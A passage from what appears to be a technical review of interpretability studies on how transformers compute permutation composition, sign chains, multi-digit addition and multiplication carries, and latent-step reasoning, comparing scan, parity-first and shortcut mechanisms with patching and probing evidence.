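The remaining candidate computes the parity of every state in a few early layers and uses a scan to compute the rest of the state. Its patching pattern depends on whether changing the permutation reverses the parity. If the parity is unchanged, only the scan matters and the shortest working prefix doubles. If the parity is reversed, the final position soon holds the wrong parity, and restoring earlier positions cannot correct it. The patched network then combines this wrong parity with the correct values for the rest of the state. The map averaged over both kinds of change has a middle region where patching restores only about half of the effect.

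Probes give a second set of predictions. A state probe tries to read the current state at each position, and a parity probe tries to read only its parity:

| Algorithm | State probe, layer by layer | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Succeeds at one more position per layer | Rises with the state probe or stays flat |
| Constant depth | Succeeds everywhere after a fixed layer | Succeeds everywhere after a fixed layer |
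| Associative scan | Succeeds at twice as many positions per layer | Rises with the state probe or stays flat |
| Parity first, then scan | Succeeds at twice as many positions per layer | Succeeds everywhere after a few layers |

The parity probe's accuracy can stay flat because a network may store states in a form where no single direction separates odd from even.

### Two groups of networks

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each task, trained on 90 per cent of them and kept the rest for analysis.

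The examined networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative scan and the other the parity-first method. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five, even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data. Patching and probing always gave the same classification for each network. No network showed the step-by-step or the constant-depth pattern.

The absence of step-by-step networks is not very surprising. At one step per layer, 12 layers reach only position 13 of 100, so training could not have produced a good network of that kind. The absence of constant-depth networks is more informative, because a constant-depth method exists for three objects. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open when training favours these compact methods over sequential or pairwise ones. A shortage of layers may be part of the answer, since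 Liu and colleagues' three-layer network for the reversible car had too few layers for a scan.

The parity-first networks contained attention heads that looked mainly at odd permutations, which is what a network needs in order to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. These are the highest scores in each kind of network:

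| Objects | Parity-first network | Associative network |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 90.1% | 3.3% |
| Five | 83.6% | 5.9% |

In a chain task, the equivalent head would attend to the equations that subtract a variable.

With three objects, the late layers of parity-first networks arranged the six states as a triangular prism. One direction separated odd states from even ones, and the other two dimensions held three clusters, each with one odd and one even state. This arrangement is consistent with a sign and a number modulo 3, although which states shared a cluster varied between networks. These networks therefore split the problem into the same kind of parts as the signed sum, but they still computed the second part by a scan.

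In the associative networks, the strongest attention links formed a tree that reached further back with each layer. The tree had redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap because the network has to predict the state at every position.

Li and colleagues warn that the patching and probing patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for an algorithm. Prefix patching shows how far a change has travelled, but a network could pass along the separate permutations in doubling jumps and combine them only at the end. Holding an intermediate result fixed, as Lin and colleagues did, would help. In the example above, steps 1 to 4 cancel out and leave x unchanged, as would four steps of x+0. Swapping position 4's activation after layer 2 between these two sequences should therefore leave a true scan's answer unchanged. The account of the parity-first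 method also does not specify how a network combines the parts of the state other than parity. Li and colleagues think this may rely on memorisation.

### How training selects a mechanism

Early in training, parity-first networks learn the parity of the state over all 100 positions, and they learn the state itself later. Associative networks improve on both at once, over longer and longer prefixes, and tend to reach a lower loss sooner.

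The two kinds of network also fail differently on long inputs. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy first fell below 98 per cent. Both kinds were accurate up to roughly the training length and then got much worse. In associative networks, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98 per cent at the same length. In parity-first networks, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the state did. The associative networks generally handled longer sequences than the parity-first ones. When the researchers trained networks in stages of increasing length, those that became associative could handle 50 permutations after training on only 25, but the parity-first ones could not.

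Architecture and starting weights affected which mechanism a model learned much more than size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity-first one if trained from random weights. For these comparisons, the researchers classified each model as associative, parity-first or neither, based on its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps. They did not repeat the patching and probing on each model.

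A preliminary task could decide the outcome:

| Preliminary task | Effect on the mechanism |
|---|---|
| Predict the parity of the state | Parity-first, even in pretrained Pythia models |
| Predict the next symbol in documents built from four "topics" | Always associative |
| Predict random symbols | No change |

The topic documents used the six permutations as their vocabulary, and each topic favoured some permutations over others. It is unclear why this should lead to a scan. Training on short sequences before long ones had no obvious effect. Two of the five GPT-2 runs became associative and the other three became parity-first.

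A model may be less likely to learn parity in a chain task. With three objects, knowing the parity raises the chance of guessing the state from one in six to one in three. In a chain modulo 23 where only the final value counts, all 23 answers are still possible if the model knows only the parity of the flips, so learning it does not immediately improve the model's guesses.

### Networks that stop at parity

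A network that learns only parity has a heuristic shortcut. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that smaller transformers often learn this shortcut. Their main networks had four layers, too few for a scan over 100 steps. The networks tracked the exact state over a short prefix and usually only the parity after that. Accuracy beyond the prefix settled near one in three for three objects and one in 60 for five, the rates expected from guessing among the states with the right parity.

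Longer training helped only a little. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one network tracked the exact state for only the first nine steps. At later steps, it identified the parity 99.67 per cent of the time, but when it got the parity right, it picked the correct state from the 12 candidates in only 8.28 per cent of cases. In tests on several tasks of this kind, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the networks' predictions for later positions. Zhang and Li prove that for long random sequences, a method that ignores order can do no better than this kind of guessing.

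*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar limit in four-layer transformers. When the models did not write out their steps, accuracy collapsed beyond a certain input length, even when training supplied every intermediate state. That length increased with depth. Liu and colleagues' three-layer network did better on the reversible car, but that result came from their best run, and the car accepts only two commands.

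Pretrained language models may track changes in another way, by gathering the relevant mentions at the last token instead of updating the state after each change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* when they asked models for the contents of a box after several objects had moved.

### LEGO: chains of plus and minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler chain in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Learning Equality and Group Operations). Every variable is 1 or -1, and each equation after the first either copies the previous variable or reverses its sign, as in a=+1, b=-a, c=b, d=-c. The prompt lists the equations in random order, and the network has to give the value of every variable.

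The researchers compared two 12-layer models, BERT and ALBERT. Both can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so an equation that comes too early in the prompt hinders them less than it hinders GPT-2. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which should make it easier for the model to repeat one step of reasoning.

When only the first six variables of a 12-variable chain were graded in training, BERT did somewhat better than chance on the seventh and failed after that. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and had some success on the ninth. Probes also showed that ALBERT computed later variables in later layers at a fairly steady rate, while BERT's progress was less regular. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ALBERT tends towards a loop that computes one variable at a time. However, the number of layers needed seemed to grow more slowly than the length of the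 chain, and 12-layer models did well on chains of 20 variables, which does not fit a strict loop.

Two attention patterns helped with longer chains. In an "association" pattern, a token attends to other copies of itself anywhere in the prompt, which links the two mentions of a variable. In a "manipulation" pattern, a token attends to its neighbours, which lets the network apply the sign within an equation. Pretrained BERT already had heads of both kinds from language pretraining, and it handled longer chains much better than BERT trained from random weights. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced the equals and minus signs with arbitrary tokens, so it did not come from knowing what the signs mean.

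To test whether the attention patterns were responsible, the researchers trained one head per layer of a randomly initialised BERT to produce each pattern on random tokens. This "mimicking" step used no real text, yet it recovered much of the benefit of pretraining.

### Counting the minus signs

When randomly initialised models were graded on all 12 variables during training, they learned the last one before almost all the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were counting minus signs. The last variable is easy to find because it is the only one that appears just once in the prompt, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and -1 if it is odd. The order of learning supports this explanation, but nobody traced the count inside the network.

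On the problems in the training data, this method is exact for the last variable, and it is what the signed sum becomes when the only operation is a change of sign. On slightly different problems it is only a heuristic. In all of these examples, an even count gives 1:

| Problem | Count of minus signs | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| a=+1, b=-a, c=b, d=-c | 2 | d=1 |
| a=+1, b=-a, b=-a | 2 | b=-1 |
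| a=+1, b=a, c=-a, c=-b | 2 | c=-1 |
| a=+1, b=-a, c=-a | 2 | b=-1, c=-1 |

Learning the shortcut also made the models worse at extending their reasoning to variables they weren't trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on the first five variables and others on the first five plus the last. The second group of models did worse on the variables just beyond the fifth, despite receiving strictly more information. Pretrained models and models with the mimicking step learned the last variable at the same time as the others or later, so they seem to have avoided the shortcut. The researchers suggest that a pretrained BERT has already learned the whole chain by the time a randomly initialized one would have found the shortcut.

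In a harder version, the variables take six values and combine like permutations of three objects. Counting minus signs no longer works, and randomly initialised models had trouble fitting even the training data. However, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn LEGO tasks by writing out its steps.

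### What a shortcut costs in later tasks

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) uses LEGO to study continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn. Its three small tasks come from the six-value version. Each has two values and two operations, one that does nothing and one that switches between the values. The tasks differ only in the names of the values and the switching operation.

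BERT and ALBERT were trained for 100 epochs on each task, with 60,000 examples per task and none from earlier tasks. The training chains had four variables, and the test chains had up to six. Both models solved four-variable chains in the first task. ALBERT generalised to the fifth and sixth variables, but BERT's accuracy on them stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

ALBERT then learned each new task faster than the one before. BERT gained less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the later tasks. Both models' accuracy on old tasks fell to almost zero after they trained on a new one. Guessing between the two old values would have scored 50 per cent, so the models were presumably answering with the new task's values. They may have kept the procedure and lost only the vocabulary. In versions with six layers and one attention head per layer, mixing in 1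 per cent of the old examples almost eliminated the forgetting in both models.

With enough attention heads, BERT could solve four-variable chains in two layers, so it was not using one layer per step. ALBERT needed at least four layers for these chains and six for good accuracy on the fifth variable, which is consistent with a loop. In the six-layer ALBERT, each equation attended mostly to the one before it in the chain. In the later layers of the six-layer BERT, attention from every equation converged on a single token in the first equation.

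Redman and colleagues interpret BERT's pattern as a shortcut and ALBERT's as a loop, but they acknowledge that attention patterns do not prove a loop. The patterns do not prove a shortcut either, since the token that attracts attention may store a count or serve some other purpose. Like Lin and colleagues, Redman and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' exact shortcuts as if they were heuristic.

The last experiment tested whether the models could combine what they had learned. The three tasks now shared one value, and the test chains moved between tasks. These are the six-layer ALBERT's approximate accuracies on the fifth variable:

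| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One task after another | 35% |
| The same, with some old examples mixed in | Nearly 60% |
| All tasks combined from the start | 85% |

Redman and colleagues linked each new task to the earlier ones by training on chains that mixed operations from both. With this training, ALBERT did about as well as when it was trained on all the tasks together from the start. BERT did not catch up in the same way, and the researchers conclude that its early shortcut had become entrenched.

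The comparison cannot establish that the shortcut caused the difference, because BERT also has many more parameters than ALBERT and doesn't share weights between layers. Zhang and colleagues earlier tried a "thin" BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT, but it failed even on chains of the training length, so it shows little about why the full-size model generalises poorly. A more direct test would give BERT the mimicking step, which seems to prevent the shortcut, and then train it on the same series of tasks. If it learned later tasks faster and could combine them, that would be much stronger evidence that the shortcut hinders both.

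## Carries and partial products in multi-digit arithmetic

Carries in ordinary addition can also form a chain. In 445+555, the units add up to 10 and send a carry to the tens. With that carry, the tens also add up to 10, and then so do the hundreds, giving 1000. If the first number were 444, no place would carry and the answer would be 999. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last digit of each number. People usually start with the units, but a model that writes from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes anything.

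Writing the answer backwards, with the units digit first, makes carrying easier because each written digit shows whether a carry came in. If the tens digits are 4 and 5 and the model has written 0 in the tens place, the units must have produced a carry, so the tens also carry 1 to the hundreds.

### Settling all the carries at once

A network can also work out the carries in parallel. It starts by marking each place according to the sum of its two digits:

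| Sum of the two digits | Mark | Carry sent to the next place |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Produce | 1 |
| 9 | Pass on | Whatever comes in |
| 8 or less | Stop | 0 |

Two neighbouring places then merge into one. The merged place takes the higher place's mark, unless that mark is "pass on", in which case it takes the lower place's mark. In 445+555, the marks from left to right are "pass on", "pass on" and "produce", which merge into "produce". The result is the same however the places are grouped, so an associative scan can merge eight places in three rounds.

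Two layers can be enough for any number of places, because the carry into a place depends only on the nearest lower place whose digits do not sum to 9. This makes the carry a memory cell that holds the last value written, one of the parts that Liu and colleagues' solvable processes break down into. Suppose $m_j$ is 1 if place *j* produces a carry, -1 if it stops one and 0 if it passes one on. A carry enters place *i* when

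$$\sum_{j<i} 2^{\,j-i}\, m_j > 0$$

The weights halve with each place, so the nearest nonzero mark outweighs all the lower marks combined. For the thousands place in 445+555, the sum is 0+0+1/8, which is positive, so a carry comes in. One layer could combine the two digits at each place and assign the mark, and the next could add the weighted marks. In longer numbers the sum can be very close to zero, so the network has to be more precise.

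### One layer and a window of three places

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, took apart a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. It writes the leading digit first and calculates each digit of the answer separately, one token before it has to write it. For the thousands digit, the heads divide the work like this:

| Head | Place | What it finds out |
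|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tens | Whether the digits produce a carry |
| 2 | Hundreds | Whether they produce a carry, sum to 9 or do neither |
| 3 | Thousands | The sum of the digits modulo 10 |

The MLP then turns each of the 2×3×10 = 60 possible combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez did not test this step, but they did test the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On problems without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the third head, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

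This method solves 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one place. It fails on 445+555=1000 because the thousands digit depends on the units digits, which lie outside the window. The heads detect that the hundreds digits sum to 9 and that the tens digits produce no carry on their own, so the network outputs 0 for the thousands digit.

With random five-digit numbers, a three-place window should give a wrong answer 1.35 per cent of the time. A later paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a similar one-layer network failed on 12,621 problems in a million, or 1.26 per cent. If those problems were random, the window accounts for nearly all the errors.

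Neither more heads nor more training examples with long carries helped. With one layer, a head cannot skip over the places that sum to 9, because no position holds both digits of a place until after the first attention step. A head could instead weight all the lower digits by their place value, and the MLP could check whether the total is large enough for a carry. But the MLP would then have to distinguish totals like 999 and 1000, and the relative difference between them shrinks tenfold with each extra place.

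### Two layers and long carries

Quirke and colleagues found that the smallest network to do much better had two layers with three heads each. They made long carries and other hard cases more common in 60 per cent of the training data and tested each network on a million problems:

| Digits | Layers | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5–10 | 2 | 0–2 |
| 11–13 | 2 | 1–3 |
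| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

Including networks for subtraction and for both operations, they trained 46, of which 29 made fewer than ten errors per million.

The researchers describe an algorithm with the same three marks, written 1, U (for uncertain) and 0. In a five-digit network, the outputs of some heads formed three clusters, one for each mark. An automated search found the parts that the algorithm needs in all 27 accurate networks that can add. In one network with 152 components, they left only the 48 on their map in place and replaced the rest with averages. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it kept none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

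Activation patching in four networks gives more direct evidence. Swapping only the carry that decides a digit changed that digit, while similar swaps that left the carry unchanged did not. But the results do not entirely match the algorithm, which computes every carry by the time the network reaches the equals sign. The networks computed early on which places produce a carry, but computed the longer carry chains only at the positions where they write the answer.

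Two layers cannot pass a carry through 13 places one layer at a time, so these networks must combine the places in parallel. Quirke and colleagues found that the component that applies the carry switches abruptly between "carry" and "no carry", like a step function. This would fit a weighted sum followed by a threshold. However, they did not show that any particular head selects the deciding place, so the networks' parallel method is unknown. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also reports parallel work in two-layer networks, where a head adds the digits at one place while collecting information about earlier sums.

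The same scheme works for subtraction, where a place passes on a borrow if its two digits are equal. Quirke and colleagues copied 48 components of an addition network into a larger one and trained it on both operations. The larger network used 42 of them for addition and 40 for subtractions with a positive answer, so many components served both.

### Running sums in multiplication

In multiplication, each place adds up several products, and the carries can be much larger than 1. Number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. The digit $c_k$ of the product comes from a running sum $\hat{c}_k$:

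$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10$$

These are the first four places of 8331×5015 = 41,779,965:

| Place | Sum of the products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5+1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5+3×1+1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5+3×1+3×0+1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |

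Each running sum contains everything needed for the next place. Even a network that writes the units first cannot simply read the carries off the digits it has written. A written digit determines the incoming carry only up to a multiple of ten, and carries in four-digit multiplication can reach about 30.

### The same network with and without written steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two transformers of identical design to multiply four-digit numbers. Each had two layers with four heads per layer, started from random weights and output the units digit first. The one trained only on problems and answers solved less than 1 per cent of test problems, although it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. A 12-layer network did no better.

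The other network learned by implicit chain of thought, in which training begins with written steps and gradually removes them. For 12×34, the steps would be 48, then 360 with the running total 408. In each pass through the 80,800 training problems, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps. By the end of training, the network was given only the problem and wrote the answer directly, and it solved every test problem.

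A two-layer architecture can therefore multiply four-digit numbers in this format, and the first network failed because of its training. To find out what it had not learned, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, early input digits had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer. Linear probes also recovered the running sums much more accurately from the successful network, though this does not show that the network uses them.

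### How the successful network finds its products

In the successful network's first layer, a head typically attends to two digits, one from each number, and stores information about them at the current position. The second layer reads the relevant information from several of these positions. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree.

For the hundreds digit of 8331×5015, these are the pairs of digits that the second layer can collect:

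| Position | Digits stored there by the first layer | Products |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | 3×5 = 15 |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | 3×1 = 3; 1×0 = 0 |
| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | 3×5 = 15; 1×1 = 1 |

The hundreds products, 15, 3 and 0, add up to 18. The tens products, 15 and 1, add up to 16, which carries 1 into the hundreds. This makes the running sum 19, so the network writes 9. The units product, 5, could also affect the carry, but Bai and colleagues are not sure where the network gets that product.

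The tree comes from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which show where information could travel but not what later layers do with it. It is also unclear whether the positions store products. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, which gives each pair a distinct vector but doesn't multiply the digits. An MLP has to do the multiplication, either before or after the second layer collects the pair. Swapping a stored 2 and 6 for a 3 and 4 would help settle this, because the product is 12 in both cases.

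The network represents digits by waves, as the modular adders do. Just before the output, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, lie directly opposite each other. A constant and five waves explained a median of 99 per cent of the variation across digits in this last layer, and 84 per cent in the embeddings. Five waves would explain about 56 per cent of the variation in ten random numbers, so the pattern in the embeddings is real but weaker than it would seem from the 84 per cent alone.

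### Why the middle digits stall

The network trained only on answers learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. Only those four still produced a learning signal, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a solution that lacks the long-range connections these digits need.

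The number of products in each place cannot explain this pattern, because the network learned the hundreds digit, which needs three products, but not the millions digit, which needs only one. The millions digit depends on carries from every lower place, which fits the researchers' explanation. The highest digit is an exception because the network has already seen the digit below it. In the example, the product is 8×5 = 40 and the written digit is 1, so the last running sum is either 41 or 51 and the highest digit is 4 or 5.

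To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues also trained the failing design to predict the running sum for each digit, using linear readouts attached to two heads in the second layer. The network then reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing written steps. It formed a similar attention tree, along with a head that attended to all the digits it needed at once. But the extra task also supplied the hardest intermediate values as training targets, so its success does not show whether the distance between digits or the number of steps had caused the difficulty.

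Other results suggest that the failure is less general than the paper's title implies. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer transformer got no five-digit products right. Adding layers raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent, and also writing the units first raised it to 99.9 per cent, without writing out intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues also wrote the units first, but their 12-layer network failed. The two papers used different network widths, training data and learning rates, and neither tests which of these matters.

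### Is the difficulty in the layout?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems to require connections between distant digits only because researchers write the numbers in a line and ask a transformer to solve the problem in one pass.

Wei's alternative starts with a grid that holds the product of every pair of binary digits. At each step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where neighbouring cells add them up and pass on carries. Each cell uses only its own contents and those of the cells next to it. Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same local rule to every cell, on single steps of problems with 2 to 6 binary digits. The network has 321 parameters and was right on every problem in tests with up to 4,096 digits. The longest of these took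 4,106 steps.

Despite the word "mirage", Wei accepts, as Bai and colleagues do, that a digit of the product can depend on distant digits of the input. In the grid, that influence crosses the whole distance over many steps, which Wei does not count as long-range dependency. The automaton also gets more help than Bai and colleagues' network, which has to compute the partial products itself and produce each digit in a single pass through two layers. The automaton's grid already contains all the partial products, and it is trained on the correct next state after every step.

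As a remedy, Bai and colleagues keep the digits in a line and change the training, while Wei holds that the layout and the network have to change together. For numbers of a fixed length, the evidence favours Bai and colleagues, because their two-layer network solves the task with the digits in a line. Wei's method handles longer numbers far better, though Bai and colleagues did not test these. The grid alone is not enough, because transformers trained on it predicted single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly.

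Training the automaton on final answers alone would show how much its performance depends on training with the correct intermediate states. Giving the partial products to a transformer that answers in one pass would show how much the grid helps.

A much smaller change of layout can also make multiplication learnable. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems, with the most significant digit first and no written steps. With a space between digits, three networks solved 89, 80 and 78 per cent of problems. Without spaces, the only network they trained solved 1 per cent. They suggest that a space gives the network a free position for working out the next digit, whereas without spaces the same position also has to represent the previous digit.

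That result weakens both explanations, because the numbers are still written in a line and training uses only the answers. But the networks handle numbers of only one length, so the result is not evidence against Wei's claim about longer numbers.

The networks with spaces also appear to use carries. At the space before a digit, the network represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues patched this position in one network from problems with a carry of 5 into problems with a carry of 10, using pairs whose products for that place had the same sum. For the thousands digit, the answer changed as predicted in 46 per cent of cases when they patched after the third layer and 84 per cent after the fifth. Because the sums matched, the position might hold the running sum instead of the carry alone. Patching between problems with different sums would test which it holds.

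### Which digits networks learn first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in 349+102+382+907 = 1740. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, the reverse of the order used in the schoolbook method. When the networks wrote the units first, they still learned the digits from thousands to units, but more slowly overall.

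A network that has not learned the units digit cannot be using the schoolbook method to find the thousands digit. The units rarely affect the thousands digit, so a network that ignored the units of all four numbers could still get it right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The highest digit of an input number helps predict the highest digit of the answer, since large numbers tend to have large sums. But no single input digit helps predict the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers still make every value of that digit equally likely. Once the carry out of a place is known, an input digit in that place helps predict the answer digit there. The researchers propose that the network learns the strongest of these relationships first,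 which then allows it to learn the next one.

They tested this by replacing the thousands digit of the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, accuracy on most of the lower digits was still close to chance. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the model learning the schoolbook method, in which the units digit does not depend on any other place.

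Networks of up to 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with a billion parameters followed the same order. Training with written steps changed the order but did not produce the schoolbook order.

The order varies with the kind of addition. Qiu and colleagues found that their network learned the units digit first when adding two numbers. Quirke and Barez reported in the 2023 version of *Understanding Addition in Transformers* that a similar network learned the leading digit first, but in the 2024 version they reported that it learned the units digit first. The units digit may be easier to learn with two numbers than with four because two units digits have only 100 combinations, while four have 10,000.

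In multiplication, networks usually learn from both ends. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, and Satariyan and colleagues saw it in products of four-digit numbers. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network shows the same pattern in its accuracy on five-digit products, where guessing would score 10 per cent:

| Digit of the answer, from the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th–8th | 9th | 10th |
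|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 39.9 | 13.4 | 9.5–12.3 | 32.6 | 100 |

The order in which a network learns digits does not establish the order in which it calculates them after training. Zhao and colleagues looked only at outputs, so their results do not rule out a network that first learns to estimate the leading digits and later replaces the estimates with proper carries. Satariyan and colleagues' patching results are more direct evidence about a trained network. The schoolbook method computes the highest digit of a four-digit product last, because that digit is the final carry. In all three of their networks, the position for that digit already held enough information after the second layer to determine it, while patching the middle digits took effect only in later layers.

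## Models that compute in latent steps before answering

Latent reasoning, like written reasoning, lets a transformer take more successive steps than it has layers, but it produces no text. Before answering, the model produces a fixed number of vectors and uses each one as its next input. A three-layer model that takes six of these latent steps can send information through up to 21 layers in a row. That is ample depth for a sequential circuit, but training may not produce one.

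### Coconut and CODI

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the model's final vector back as input without first turning it into a token. Their method, Coconut, starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces them with latent steps in stages, beginning with the first. The loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so a latent step need not hold the result of the written step it replaced.

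*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both teacher and student at the same time. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student takes six latent steps instead. Training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon just before the answer. On GSM8k, a set of school word problems, a GPT-2 trained this way got 43.7 per cent right, compared with 44.1 per cent for a GPT-2 that wrote out its steps, 34.1 per cent for Coconut and 19.1 per cent for a GPT-2 that answered directly.

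### Two and three multiplications

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, by Liang and Pan, examines CODI on a task with known intermediate values. Each problem is a list of numbers from 1 to 49, and the rule is

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Each use of the rule is a hop. For the inputs 6, 7 and 4, the first hop gives 6×7+1 = 43 and the second gives 43×4+1 = 173, or 23 modulo 50. The main model has three layers with two attention heads each, and takes six latent steps between a start marker and an end marker.

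Liang and Pan read the vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier activation. On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate result (43 in the example) an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at every latent step. Linear probes recovered the intermediate result almost perfectly. They could not recover the last input at the latent steps but could at the answer position.

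The researchers then doubled one input and patched in activations from the original run. When they doubled the second input, patching the start marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching the first latent step restored about 80 per cent of answers and patching the second restored up to about 70 per cent, while patching later steps restored none. When they doubled the last input, patching the latent steps restored no answers, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored all of them. The last input therefore goes straight to the answer position, where the model combines it with the intermediate result.

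They also swapped activations between problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. Replacing the 43 with a 19, for instance, should change the answer from 23 to 27. In a separate test, they blocked the answer position from reading the latent steps and both markers, which cut accuracy to 3.8 per cent, and then unblocked one position at a time:

| Position | Answers that switched as predicted after a swap | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
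|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

A swap at the start marker has a large effect because every latent step follows from it. By the fifth step, the answer position can read the same number from earlier steps, so replacing one late copy changes almost nothing. The late copies are readable and partly usable, but the model does not depend on them.

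These tests show that the model uses the intermediate result, but that result is already present at the start marker, before the first latent step. On two-hop problems, the latent steps therefore mostly store a number the model has already computed.

Three-hop problems, which have two intermediate results, give better evidence of sequential computation. The first result became readable early in the latent steps, and the second was readable mainly at the end marker. Patching the early latent steps restored many answers after a change to either of the first two inputs, while patching the end marker worked best after a change to the third. In some training runs, however, only the second result appeared.

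### Longer chains

In problems with four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. In a seven-hop problem, the sixth state appeared in the early latent steps and the seventh later, but the states before them did not appear. The last input still went directly to the answer position. The pattern persisted up to 31 hops.

A lack of latent steps does not explain this. Liang and Pan varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 on 31-hop problems, and models with more steps did not reliably go through more states. Changing the number of layers and heads also made little difference. The teacher's written solutions mattered more. The late states remained readable when the researchers stopped aligning the student with the teacher, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's training.

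The model may use the early inputs despite the missing states. Two hops with inputs x and y merge into one operation, "multiply by xy, then add y+1", so an associative scan could solve the task without computing every state. The probes tested for inputs, states and answers, but not for products such as xy. However, the model cannot have learned an exact method, because it solved only 44 per cent of problems with up to 32 inputs.

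An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained without latent steps, showed the opposite pattern. On five-hop problems, each state was readable at the next input, as if the model were working through the chain. The model had only three layers, too few to give each hop its own. In a five-layer version, the states were no longer readable.

### Steps that lose information

Some steps of this task discard information about the earlier state. For example, the result of multiplying by 10 modulo 50 depends only on the state modulo 5. The states 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48 all give 30, and then 31 after adding 1. Ten states lead to each result, so the original state can't be recovered from the result in any later step.

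Modulo 41, the same multiplication loses no information, because different states always lead to different states. For example, 3, 8 and 13 lead to 31, 40 and 8. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 37 recovers the previous state, because 10×37 is 1 modulo 41. Since 41 is prime, every multiplier from 1 to 40 has an inverse like this.

Over several steps the difference grows. Starting from any state s, the inputs 10, 3 and 5 give

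$$5\,(3\,(10s+1)+1)+1 = 150s+21$$

This is always 21 modulo 50, so a model that receives these three inputs can ignore everything before them. It is 27s+21 modulo 41, which takes 41 different values as s varies.

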